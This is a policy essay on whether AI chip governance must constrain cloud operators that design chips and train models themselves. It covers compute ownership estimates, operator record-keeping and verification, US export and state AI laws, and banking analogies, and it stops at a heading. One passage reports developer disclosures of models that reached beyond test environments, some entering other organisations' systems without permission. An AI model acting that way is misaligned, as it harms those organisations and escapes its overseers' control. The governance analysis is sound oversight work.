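# Whether AI chip governance must constrain cloud operators themselves

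## Cloud operators, their own AI chips and the idea of governing chips

AI chip governance is the attempt to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence by setting rules for the hardware it runs on. An AI chip here is a high-end data-centre processor that does the vast number of multiplications a neural network needs, many at once. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind. The term excludes the graphics card in a games machine and the small AI circuit in a phone. People in the field call the computing power these chips supply "compute".

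*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest early statement of the idea of governing AI chips. It compares data, algorithms and computing power as technical inputs to an AI system. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object, and whoever holds it can keep other people from using it. Large clusters of chips draw so much electricity that they are easy to find, their capacity is easy to measure, and only a handful of companies can make the chips. A government could use these facts to see who is building what, influence who gets capacity, and stop a project that breaks a rule. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given result, and that a narrow system, such as one with a military purpose, can be dangerous without much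 computing. They therefore want small-scale computing left alone, and the idea is mostly about very large projects.

*AI Chip Owners*, a running estimate by the research group Epoch AI of who owns the world's AI hardware, counts chips in H100-equivalents. To convert a number of chips, it multiplies that number by the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second relative to Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a laboratory with one million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Each run would then use tens of thousands of H100-equivalents.

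Developers need so many chips because they want to finish training in months. A training run that takes three months on 20,000 chips would take 5,000 years on one. Sites have grown to meet this demand. Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, had about 250,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 and about 510,000 in March 2026. A project of that size needs buildings, a grid connection and a willing supplier, and a government can intervene at each of these points.

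### Who owns the capacity

Most developers of leading models do not own the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A cloud operator (or "operator") is a company that owns and runs data centres full of AI chips, whether for customers, for itself or for both. The few largest operators (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) are called hyperscalers. Unlike the others, Meta has no cloud business and runs its chips for itself.

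Epoch AI estimates that these five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This was the latest share it had published as of late November 2026. Google alone held around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of these were TPUs (tensor processing units), the chips Google designs for itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total.

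The 71% looks more exact than it is. In a newsletter about the same data, Epoch AI wrote of "about two-thirds". Epoch AI works from chip vendors' revenue, analysts' estimates and company statements, because the operators publish no inventories. Several things stay out of the count or blur it:

- Meta and Microsoft also make chips of their own, in far smaller numbers than Google and Amazon, and Epoch AI does not count them.
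- The ownership shares published in April 2026 omit chips that smugglers took into China. Epoch AI has since put these at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025, a wide range, though even the top of it is under a tenth of the world total.
- A chip enters the count when its vendor books the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches it on.
- Some data centres have joint owners, and Epoch AI assigns each to a single company.
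- The data do not show in which country a chip stands.

None of this would change the picture of a few companies holding most of the capacity. A harder problem for anyone who wants to govern that capacity is that knowing who owns the chips does not show how they are used. Epoch AI distinguishes three uses a hyperscaler has for its chips. It rents them to customers, gives them to its own AI laboratory, and runs products such as search and ad ranking on them. Epoch AI cannot tell which use takes up the most capacity. Its median estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million. That interval covers a fifth to a half of Google's 5 million. It is so wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its fleet, and a better estimate would require information from Google.

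The median estimates for the five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 30% of the world total. The same hyperscalers hold much of the rest and use it for other work. In principle, a large operator could move capacity from ranking advertisements to training a model without buying any chips, so monitoring purchases would not reveal the change.

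### Chips that operators design for themselves

Merchant chips are chips that their designers sell to others, as Nvidia does with its GPUs. Operators design in-house chips for their own data centres. Four of the five hyperscalers have in-house chips, and Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) surveys the programmes (an ASIC is a chip for one kind of task).

Google's in-house chip program is the oldest and largest. It has developed seven generations of TPU with the chip company Broadcom since 2014, and the newest of those with MediaTek as well. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops its Trainium chips with help from Marvell. By October 2025 Amazon had about 500,000 Trainium2 chips running for Anthropic at one campus in Indiana. Meta uses its MTIA chips to run finished models on Facebook and Instagram, but still trains its most capable ("frontier") models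 on Nvidia hardware. Microsoft's Maia 200 also runs finished models, including OpenAI's. Oracle has no comparable chip. TPU and Trainium are therefore the in-house chips that matter most at present for training dangerous models. Based on the figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Google and Amazon accounted for slightly over 25% of the new capacity that the leading chip suppliers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. The designs also change fast. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts four new TPU systems from Google in a single year.

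The chip policies that governments have tried fit in-house chips poorly. The United States controls AI chips mainly at the border. When a chipmaker sells to an outside customer, officials can refuse the licence, question the buyer or go after a middleman. A TPU that Google keeps has no outside buyer, although Broadcom books revenue when it delivers TPUs to Google. Most of the hyperscalers' chips still cross a border at least once, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them. American export law covers shipments as well as sales, so Google could not simply send TPUs to its own building in a restricted country.

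Export controls determine who gets a chip. When a cloud operator designs its own chip and sends it from the factory to its own data centre in the United States, the recipient is obvious, and officials have no further occasion to ask about it. Information about what the chip then computes, and for whom, stays inside the company. Rented merchant chips present some of the same difficulty. Epoch AI notes that, as of early 2026, American export controls allowed Chinese companies to rent leading American chips in data centres outside China. With a merchant chip, though, the seller at least has a record of the sale.

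### "Never sold" is becoming less true

Until 2026, outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud. In the second quarter of that year, Google delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres for the first time, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026), published in July. Google did not name the buyers. The revenue was small, and Google expected more in 2027.

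Google's TPU business had grown by October, when the head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian, called TPU sales "a meaningful contributor" to the unit's revenue growth, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Google had also agreed to supply TPU systems through Oracle and through Crux AI, an infrastructure company. In the same month, Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported that Meta, another hyperscaler, was serving AI models in production on TPUs in its own data centers.

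Amazon is some way behind. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders in April 2026 that selling racks of Trainium to third parties was "quite possible" (Slashdot, *Amazon May Sell Trainium AI Chips To Third Parties*). By June, Amazon was in talks to place the chips in data centres it does not own, again with no customers named (Shopifreaks, *Amazon is in talks to sell its Trainium AI chips*, 2026).

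A TPU in somebody else's data centre is for most purposes a merchant chip. It has a buyer whom export officials can ask about and who can physically inspect the hardware. How far this solves the problem depends on what share of its TPUs Google sells, and in July it was still keeping most of them, to use or to rent out. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that sales would have to fit around what Google needs for developing its own frontier models. By stated policy, then, Google keeps the chips it needs for the work of most concern to chip governance. Epoch AI's ownership figures do not yet reflect sales. They attribute every TPU and Trainium chip up to the end of 2025 to Google or Amazon, and Epoch AI plans to revisit this as sales begin.

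### Developer, operator, chip

A rule about computing power can work in three ways. It can apply to the developer of a model, for example by requiring a report before a large training run begins. It can apply to the operator of the data centre through an operator-level obligation, which is a legal duty to identify customers, keep records, or report or refuse certain uses. Or it can work through an on-chip mechanism, a function in the chip or its firmware that reports or limits how the chip is used. Sastry and colleagues list proposals of all three kinds, from reports by developers and cloud providers to physical limits on how many chips can be networked together.

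These three lines of defence may not be independent. Whether one would hold if another failed depends on who fills the roles, which differs between data centres.

| Developer | Operator | Chip designer | Separate companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at Abilene | Oracle | Nvidia | 3 |
| Anthropic, on Trainium in Indiana | Amazon | Amazon | 2 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX), at its Memphis sites | xAI | Nvidia | 2 |
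| Google DeepMind, on TPUs | Google | Google | 1 |

At Abilene, Oracle, as the cloud operator, could detect a false report from OpenAI about a training run. If both companies reported falsely, this might still be detectable through whatever Nvidia had built into the chips. When Google DeepMind trains on TPUs, Google is the developer, the cloud operator and the chip designer, so no separate company in any of these roles can check its reports.

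In security engineering, a threat model states whom a safeguard must withstand and what that party is assumed able to do. A safeguard can work against one party and fail against another, which is a flaw only if it was meant to stop both. The threat model behind export controls features a smuggler or a front company, while the one behind most operator-level obligations features a customer who might rent chips under a false name or train something forbidden on them. Both assume that the large operator is on the regulator's side. Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips smugglers took into China also assumes that none of those credited to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI were diverted there. This assumption is reasonable, since most of the smuggling appears to run through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia.

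The industry already treats the operator as a possible adversary in confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide a customer's code and data from the machine's operator. Customers want it because they would rather not have to trust the operator. Google's TPU 8tx, due in 2027, will encrypt data on the chip for this purpose, according to Slashdot's *Google Unveils Two New Specialized AI Chips* (2026). In Google's own cloud, this protection is supposed to keep data hidden from Google, which also designed it.

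Chip governance may also need to treat the cloud operator as a potential threat. An operator might train a dangerous model itself, act under compulsion from a state, or misreport what its machines are doing. It would have far more control than a smuggler or a dishonest customer, because it holds the chips, runs the network between them, employs the people who maintain them and keeps the logs. If the chips are in-house, the operator also designed the hardware that a verifier (a regulator, an auditor or another state checking compliance) would rely on to check its claims.

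## The case for relying on the operator as enforcer

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out the idea of the operator as enforcer most fully. Under rules for developers, the paper argues, a government mostly has to trust what a developer reports about its training runs, and developers have growing reasons to distort those reports. But a developer that rents tens of thousands of chips cannot hide them from the operator that runs them. The operator could therefore act as an intermediary between the developer and the regulator, much as a bank does between its customers and the authorities that look for laundered money.

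The operator would have four roles. As a securer, it protects buildings, machines and networks against thieves who want a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). As a record keeper, it stores who used which chips and for how long. As a verifier, it checks that customers are who they claim to be and that each workload (a computing job, such as training a model) matches what the customer declared. As an enforcer, it slows or pauses a customer's work, or cuts off access.

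Heim and colleagues would often let the operator keep its records private until it receives a warrant or has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For very large training runs, a regulator might want a report in advance, and the operator could withhold access to the chips until the developer proves it has notified the government.

Operators already keep detailed records and close the accounts of customers who break their terms as part of ordinary business. Their security is good enough against opportunistic hackers, though Heim and colleagues think it is almost certainly too weak against state-backed ones. The verifier's job is the newest of the four, and most of the argument depends on it.

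### What the operator can tell from its own records

An operator needs data to bill customers and maintain its machines, and much of that data would also be useful to a regulator. Heim and colleagues used privacy policies and interviews with six commercial operators to establish what data operators have.

| Records | Examples | Do operators have them? | Can a customer falsify them? |
|---|---|---|---|
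| Customer details | Name, bank card, internet address | Yes | Much of them |
| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Data on the cluster (the linked group of machines) | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Data on single machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
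| The workload itself | Code, training data | No, by design | Not applicable |

To tell training from other work, an operator first looks at size. Only a few of its set-ups are large and well connected enough to train a frontier model, so it needs to check only the few customers who have rented one. It then compares data from those machines with the pattern of known training runs. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with distinctive traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. The customer also declares what the workload is. Software checks the declaration against the data, and staff follow up when the result is unclear.

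Early tests of such software went well, but on an easier task. Researchers trained classifiers on records of more than 3,000 workloads, and the classifiers distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues point out that the researchers had run most of the workloads themselves, on few types of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Workload patterns also change as training methods do. In reinforcement learning, which now makes up a large share of training, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from their scores, and much of that work resembles serving users.

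Counting is more robust than classifying. An operator can estimate the computing that a customer used as

C = N × p × t × u

where N is the number of chips, p the peak operations per second of each, t the time in seconds and u the share of the peak that the chips reach in practice. All but u come from the bill and the chip's data sheet. Counters on the chip, memory traffic and power draw can refine the estimate. Even if the operator has no idea what the customer is running, C for all the customer's chips together is a ceiling on any single training run there.

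In 2023, the United States set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of that size needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. Using the H100's rated speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second, the number is closer to 38,000. Either way, very few customers have that many chips, and their operators know who they are.

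A customer could try to stay under a threshold by splitting the work, as money launderers split deposits. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider developers who train in stages under several accounts, spread one run over several operators at once, or disguise training as something else. They conclude that operators could probably detect all three well enough to stretch a covert run to three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date. They treat only customers as adversaries, and their method assumes that operators record the key data, check identities and pass on information about large workloads.

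### The duties in American law

American lawmakers and officials have tried several versions of the idea, and little of it is in force.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach chips that an operator uses itself, at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Yes, through reports by the company itself |
| Customer-identification proposal (2024) | Commerce Department did not make it final | No, foreign customers only |
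| Export rule on remote access (2026) | In force since 19 November, open for comment until 19 January 2027 | No |
| Cloud Security Act (2026) | Bill, not law | No, customers with links to US adversaries only |
| Chip Security Act | Passed a House committee in March 2026, in talks over the annual defence bill | No, exported chips only |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came closest to covering everyone. Developers had to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and companies had to declare the location of any cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. A company such as Google, training its own model in its own data center, had to do both. But it would have been reporting on itself, and the order didn't specify how to check the reports. Operators also had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a very large model.

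In January 2024 the department proposed rules to carry out that last duty. They would have required operators and their foreign resellers to run customer-identification programmes to verify foreign customers and the people who ultimately own them. The proposal did not cover American customers because it relied on emergency powers over dealings with foreign persons. The government could use the Defense Production Act to demand information from domestic companies, but Heim and colleagues note that the act sets up no continuing system of checks. They concluded that oversight of domestic training would probably need a new statute, which Congress has not passed.

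The export rule of November 2026 is the first of these measures to bind data centres on a large scale. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, so Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries must investigate their customers, including their indirect owners.

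How much the operator has to know depends on the rule's details. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's account, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, in one data centre or across several that work as one. A customer just below it would need about twelve years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, on the assumptions used above. The licence requirement depends on "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction, but an operator that takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived must then get a licence. Operators already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November.

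None of this applies to an American operator's own work in the United States. The duty arises when chips leave the country, or move or change use abroad, and it concerns customers with ties to listed countries. The rule also treats American companies as safer. It adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the transactions are reported.

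The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar announced in June 2026, treats operators more gently. According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, from Gottheimer's office, the bill would allow operators to voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers with ties to US adversaries. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar says the bill "will require" operators to verify who their users are. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026), which cites the bill's text, also describes identity checks as compulsory. These accounts are consistent if the bill requires identity checks but leaves reporting optional. On any reading, the bill concerns certain foreign customers.

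The Chip Security Act relies less on the operator's word, at least in name. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require advanced chips that go abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment, to show whether anyone has diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be a function of the chip or its software, such as a location check using timed signals, or a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" visits give a cheat time to move things out of the building, whereas nuclear inspectors come unannounced. A TPU that Google sends to its own data centre in Europe might well fall under the act. The mechanism would then have to show that the chip is still in Europe, but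 would not have to show what it computes.

The act's chances have improved. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of chip bills that committee members want in the final defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

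### The argument and its premises

Most of these measures share a line of reasoning that their supporters seldom write out in full. It has four premises.

1. The operator can see the use that the rule is about.
2. The operator is separate from the party under scrutiny.
3. The operator is free to report what it sees.
4. The operator reports truthfully.

If all four premises hold, a regulator who relies on operators will learn of the uses that matter. The argument fails if any premise is false, and more than one can be false at once. For example, an operator with something to hide about its own work is neither separate nor likely to be candid.

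The argument that operators can see how much compute their customers use comes mostly from Heim and colleagues, who base it on billing data. The operator meters usage, and a customer who wants 40,000 chips for three months has to request them from the operator.

An operator that makes its money by renting out computing power plausibly has interests separate from those of the developers it hosts. Oracle earns about the same from a lawful training run by OpenAI at Abilene as from an unlawful one, so it has little reason to take legal risks for the unlawful one. An operator with many tenants can also afford to lose one. The argument is weaker where a single developer fills a whole campus, and Heim and colleagues themselves warn that an operator with close ties to a developer has unusually strong incentives to collude in false reports.

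Relying on cloud operators as enforcers assumes that they are free to report, and this is the premise a legislature can most easily make true. In the United States, they are only partly free to do so. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, current law generally prohibits companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, even when they believe that a foreign adversary is exploiting their platform. Congress solved the same problem for banks by ordering them to report suspicious transactions and shielding them from lawsuits by the customers they report. A similar shield would protect cloud operators from customers' lawsuits, but it would not help an operator whose own government ordered it to keep quiet.

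There are several reasons to expect cloud operators to report truthfully. If, as Seferis and Fist assume, fewer than ten firms can host frontier training, a regulator could keep permanent staff at each one. These firms have tens of billions of dollars in buildings and machines, so they cannot disappear overnight as a smuggler's shell company can. They depend on the state for export licences and permits, and knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime. Lying about a large training run would also require many people to stay silent, since engineers, network staff and accountants would all see some trace of it over several months, and any of them could go to a regulator or a newspaper.

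### What Microsoft knew about a customer

A 2025 case tests the premise that operators can see the relevant use. That May, Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its AI products or Azure, its cloud service, to target or harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the *Guardian*, with the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that the military intelligence agency Unit 8200 was keeping a vast store of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened a second inquiry. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in a published memo that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including figures on the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled certain services for a unit of the ministry.

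Smith also explained that Microsoft conducted the inquiry by reviewing its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages. It did not look at the customer's content, because of its privacy commitments. Smith thanked the *Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

Microsoft had the storage figures before the newspaper called, but could not tell from them what the customer was doing. Once it knew what to look for, it used its records to confirm part of the story within weeks, and it cut off a government customer. This is decent evidence that operators can keep records and enforce rules, but it gives little reason to expect them to notice misuse first.

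How far this applies to AI training depends on the rule. A large volume of stored data is not a specific sign of surveillance, but 40,000 chips working in step for three months are a fairly clear sign of training. An operator can measure what it needs to apply a rule about quantity. Many chip governance rules are about purpose, however, and these put the operator in Microsoft's position. Executive Order 14110 had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which an operator cannot identify without seeing the data. The November export rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products or posts for users. To apply the exemption to a Chinese customer, an operator has to know whether the rented chips are ranking videos or training a language model, and the customer can try to conceal this.

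### Banks as the model

Heim and colleagues take much of their design from finance. Banks identify their customers, look harder at risky ones, ask about odd transactions and report suspicions. This system produces a lot of information. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Treasury's financial crimes unit. But the system has also failed in ways that bear directly on the assumption that operators will report truthfully.

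In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to failures under the Bank Secrecy Act and to conspiracy to commit money laundering. It agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Justice Department and bank regulators. According to the Justice Department, the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024, while executives held down the budget for such controls. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

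TD Bank had nearly everything that is supposed to keep an operator honest: large assets, a licence it could lose, criminal liability, and thousands of employees handling the transactions. Some of those employees knew what was happening. When one network bought more than $1 million in bank cheques with cash in a single day, an employee asked how that was not money laundering, and a colleague replied that it certainly was. One of the launderers also bribed staff with gift cards. The bank seldom had to tell an elaborate lie because it could choose not to look. A cloud operator could do the same by never building the classifier, or by setting the alert threshold so high that it rarely flags anything. The four premises don't account for an operator that can see a use but deliberately avoids seeing it.

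One guilty plea does not show how often banks fail, and in that case the authorities did catch the bank. But they had tools that nobody yet has for computing. Examiners with legal powers regularly visit banks and read their files, and a transfer between two banks leaves a record at both. Heim and colleagues saw the need for something similar and proposed spot checks on operators, a chip registry, whistleblower protection and perhaps licences for operators. No American measure in force or before Congress would set up such supervision for data centres in the United States.

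The lack of a second record is harder to fix by statute. When a customer rents chips, an investigator can compare the customer's invoices and logs with the operator's. When an operator trains a model on its own chips, no customer has a second set of records. Power bills, and the vendor's invoices if the chips were bought, would show that the machines exist and ran, but not what they computed.

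## When the operator trains the model itself

The case for relying on operators to check developers depends on the two being separate, and how separate they are varies. Some developers rent chips from a company with no other tie to them. Others rent from a part-owner, or belong to the company that owns the chips.

Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading developers at the end of 2025 count research, training and service to users together.

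| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Tie to its operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents, partly from Microsoft, a shareholder |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Part of Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents, largely from Amazon and Google, both shareholders |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Part of Meta, which also rents |
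| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Part of SpaceX, which owns its data centres |

The three developers that are part of a chip-owning company account for about 3.2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than half of the total for the five. The intervals are wide, so the true share could be well below or well above half, but internal training is clearly not rare. Microsoft and Amazon may add to the internal total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that both could have large frontier teams of their own, though outsiders know little about the size of those teams.

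### From tenant to department

Anthropic's deal with xAI is a large arm's-length rental between companies that sell competing models. Epoch AI reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on computing in 2025.

A big training run under such a contract would appear as a large charge in both firms' records. On the assumptions used earlier for the H100, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 82 million chip-hours, which costs about $160 million at an assumed $2 an hour. If xAI billed Anthropic for far more than that in a period when Anthropic declared no such run, an investigator would have reason to ask what the hours were used for. Anthropic might answer that it used them to serve users, and xAI's data on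 network traffic and power draw would help to test that answer.

When a cloud operator owns shares in its customer, both sets of records still exist, but there is less motive to keep them accurate. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, a stake it valued at about $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Later funding rounds have probably reduced the percentage. If a report by Microsoft to a regulator delayed an OpenAI model and reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, Microsoft would lose about $1.35 billion on its shares, in addition to any lost rent. Amazon, which had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, has a similar conflict of interest.

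Part-ownership has one advantage for oversight. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that these partnerships could give cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information about developers. Microsoft therefore probably knows more than Oracle about what OpenAI trains, though it has less reason than Oracle to tell anyone. Developers have also spread their work across several operators. OpenAI, for example, now also rents from Google and Amazon. A conspiracy to hide a training run would have to include every operator that hosts part of it.

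Google DeepMind has no comparable lease to inspect. Google says that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to Google Cloud, which covers outside customers and businesses that use Google's Gemini models. DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total capacity. Alphabet, Google's parent, combines the cost of developing its general AI models with corporate overheads in one figure, under "Alphabet-level activities". An investigator examining one training run would have to rely on job schedulers and budgets that Google wrote, stores and can edit.

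A company can also quickly change how it divides its chips between internal uses. Third parties estimated that Meta used about half of its chips for recommendation systems in mid-2025. Later that year, Meta shifted sharply towards frontier AI, which outsiders know mainly because the company publicized it heavily.

### Remedies for partners, and for a single firm

Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when the operator and developer are close partners or the same firm, since both profit from rapid progress. They also argue that an AI company should not escape the rules by classing its use of chips as internal. Google Cloud would then have to treat Google DeepMind as a customer, and record and report its use. These records have some value even when one company is both provider and customer, because they commit it to a specific, dated claim that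 an investigator could later disprove.

Besides whistleblower protection, they want extra reporting and outside scrutiny for such firms. For the longer term, they suggest rules like the prudential ones that govern banks. An operator would have to show that it was independent enough from its customers, and could lose its operating licence or its access to the newest chips if it broke the rules. Antitrust law could limit the partnerships with the strongest incentives to collude.

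Much of this works better for partners than for a single firm. Microsoft could sell its OpenAI shares, or a regulator could have someone other than Microsoft check on OpenAI. Making Google and Google DeepMind independent of each other would mean breaking up the company, or at least moving its data centres into a subsidiary with its own board. Antitrust rules against collusion don't help much either, because since the Supreme Court's *Copperweld* decision of 1984, American law has treated a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary as one actor that cannot conspire with itself. A threat to withhold the newest chips is also weaker against a company that designs its own, unless the government is prepared to stop the factory from making them.

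Outside scrutiny, licences and whistleblowers still apply when one firm both runs the chips and trains the model. California enacted a narrow version of the whistleblower scheme in SB 53, its law on frontier AI. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Legislators removed contractors from the protection, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The technicians and network staff who would notice 40,000 undeclared chips in use are mostly not covered. A general California statute protects other employees who report a breach of law, but a contractor at a data centre in another state may have little to rely on.

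### The reply: developers already have duties

A hyperscaler that trains models is a developer, and laws on developers bind it directly. If a law requires Google to assess a model's risks, the duty applies no matter whose chips Google used. A further duty on Google as an operator would mostly make its legal department process the same facts twice. Plenty of regulation also works without an intermediary. Companies report their own taxes and emissions, for example, and the authorities check them.

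There is also some evidence that developers report their own failures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions recent disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta of models that reached beyond their test environments. In four cases, Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without permission. These incidents happened during testing, so a model can do harm before any customer has used it. However, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents companies have not disclosed.

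How far the reply succeeds depends on what the developer rules require. Four of them matter most for the hyperscalers.

| Measure | Duty tied to training | Duty tied to internal use | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Send the state regular risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services, Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
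| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, and file a statement of who owns the developer | The same | New office in the Department of Financial Services, Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission of models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Little, if the model never reaches the market | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
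| White House accord (September 2026) | Monitor the model's capabilities and alignment | No separate duty | Auditor that the company hires, board committee | None |

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates' revenue, so a hyperscaler could not avoid them by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model it uses internally evades the company's oversight. About every three months, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of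 any assessment of the risk from internal use.

But a developer need not tell the state about a training run or how much computing it used. The public report on a new model is due when the developer makes the model available to others, so a model that stays inside the company never needs one. The act gives the Office of Emergency Services no inspectors and no right to read a data centre's logs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. So far the arrangements for disclosure are much better developed than those for verification, and the study recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The legislature seems to have anticipated part of this problem. By January 2027 the state's Department of Technology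 must advise on updating the act's definitions, and one factor it must consider is whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model falls under them.

The penalties are small. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to another law firm's summary, Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025). Legislators had cut the figure from $10 million. Alphabet took in about $400 billion in 2025, or $1 million roughly every 80 seconds. Getting caught in a false statement about catastrophic risk would also damage a company's standing with customers and officials. However, the federal law against lying to a federal agency, which is one reason to expect operators to be truthful, generally does not cover a filing with a state office.

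### New York, Brussels and the White House

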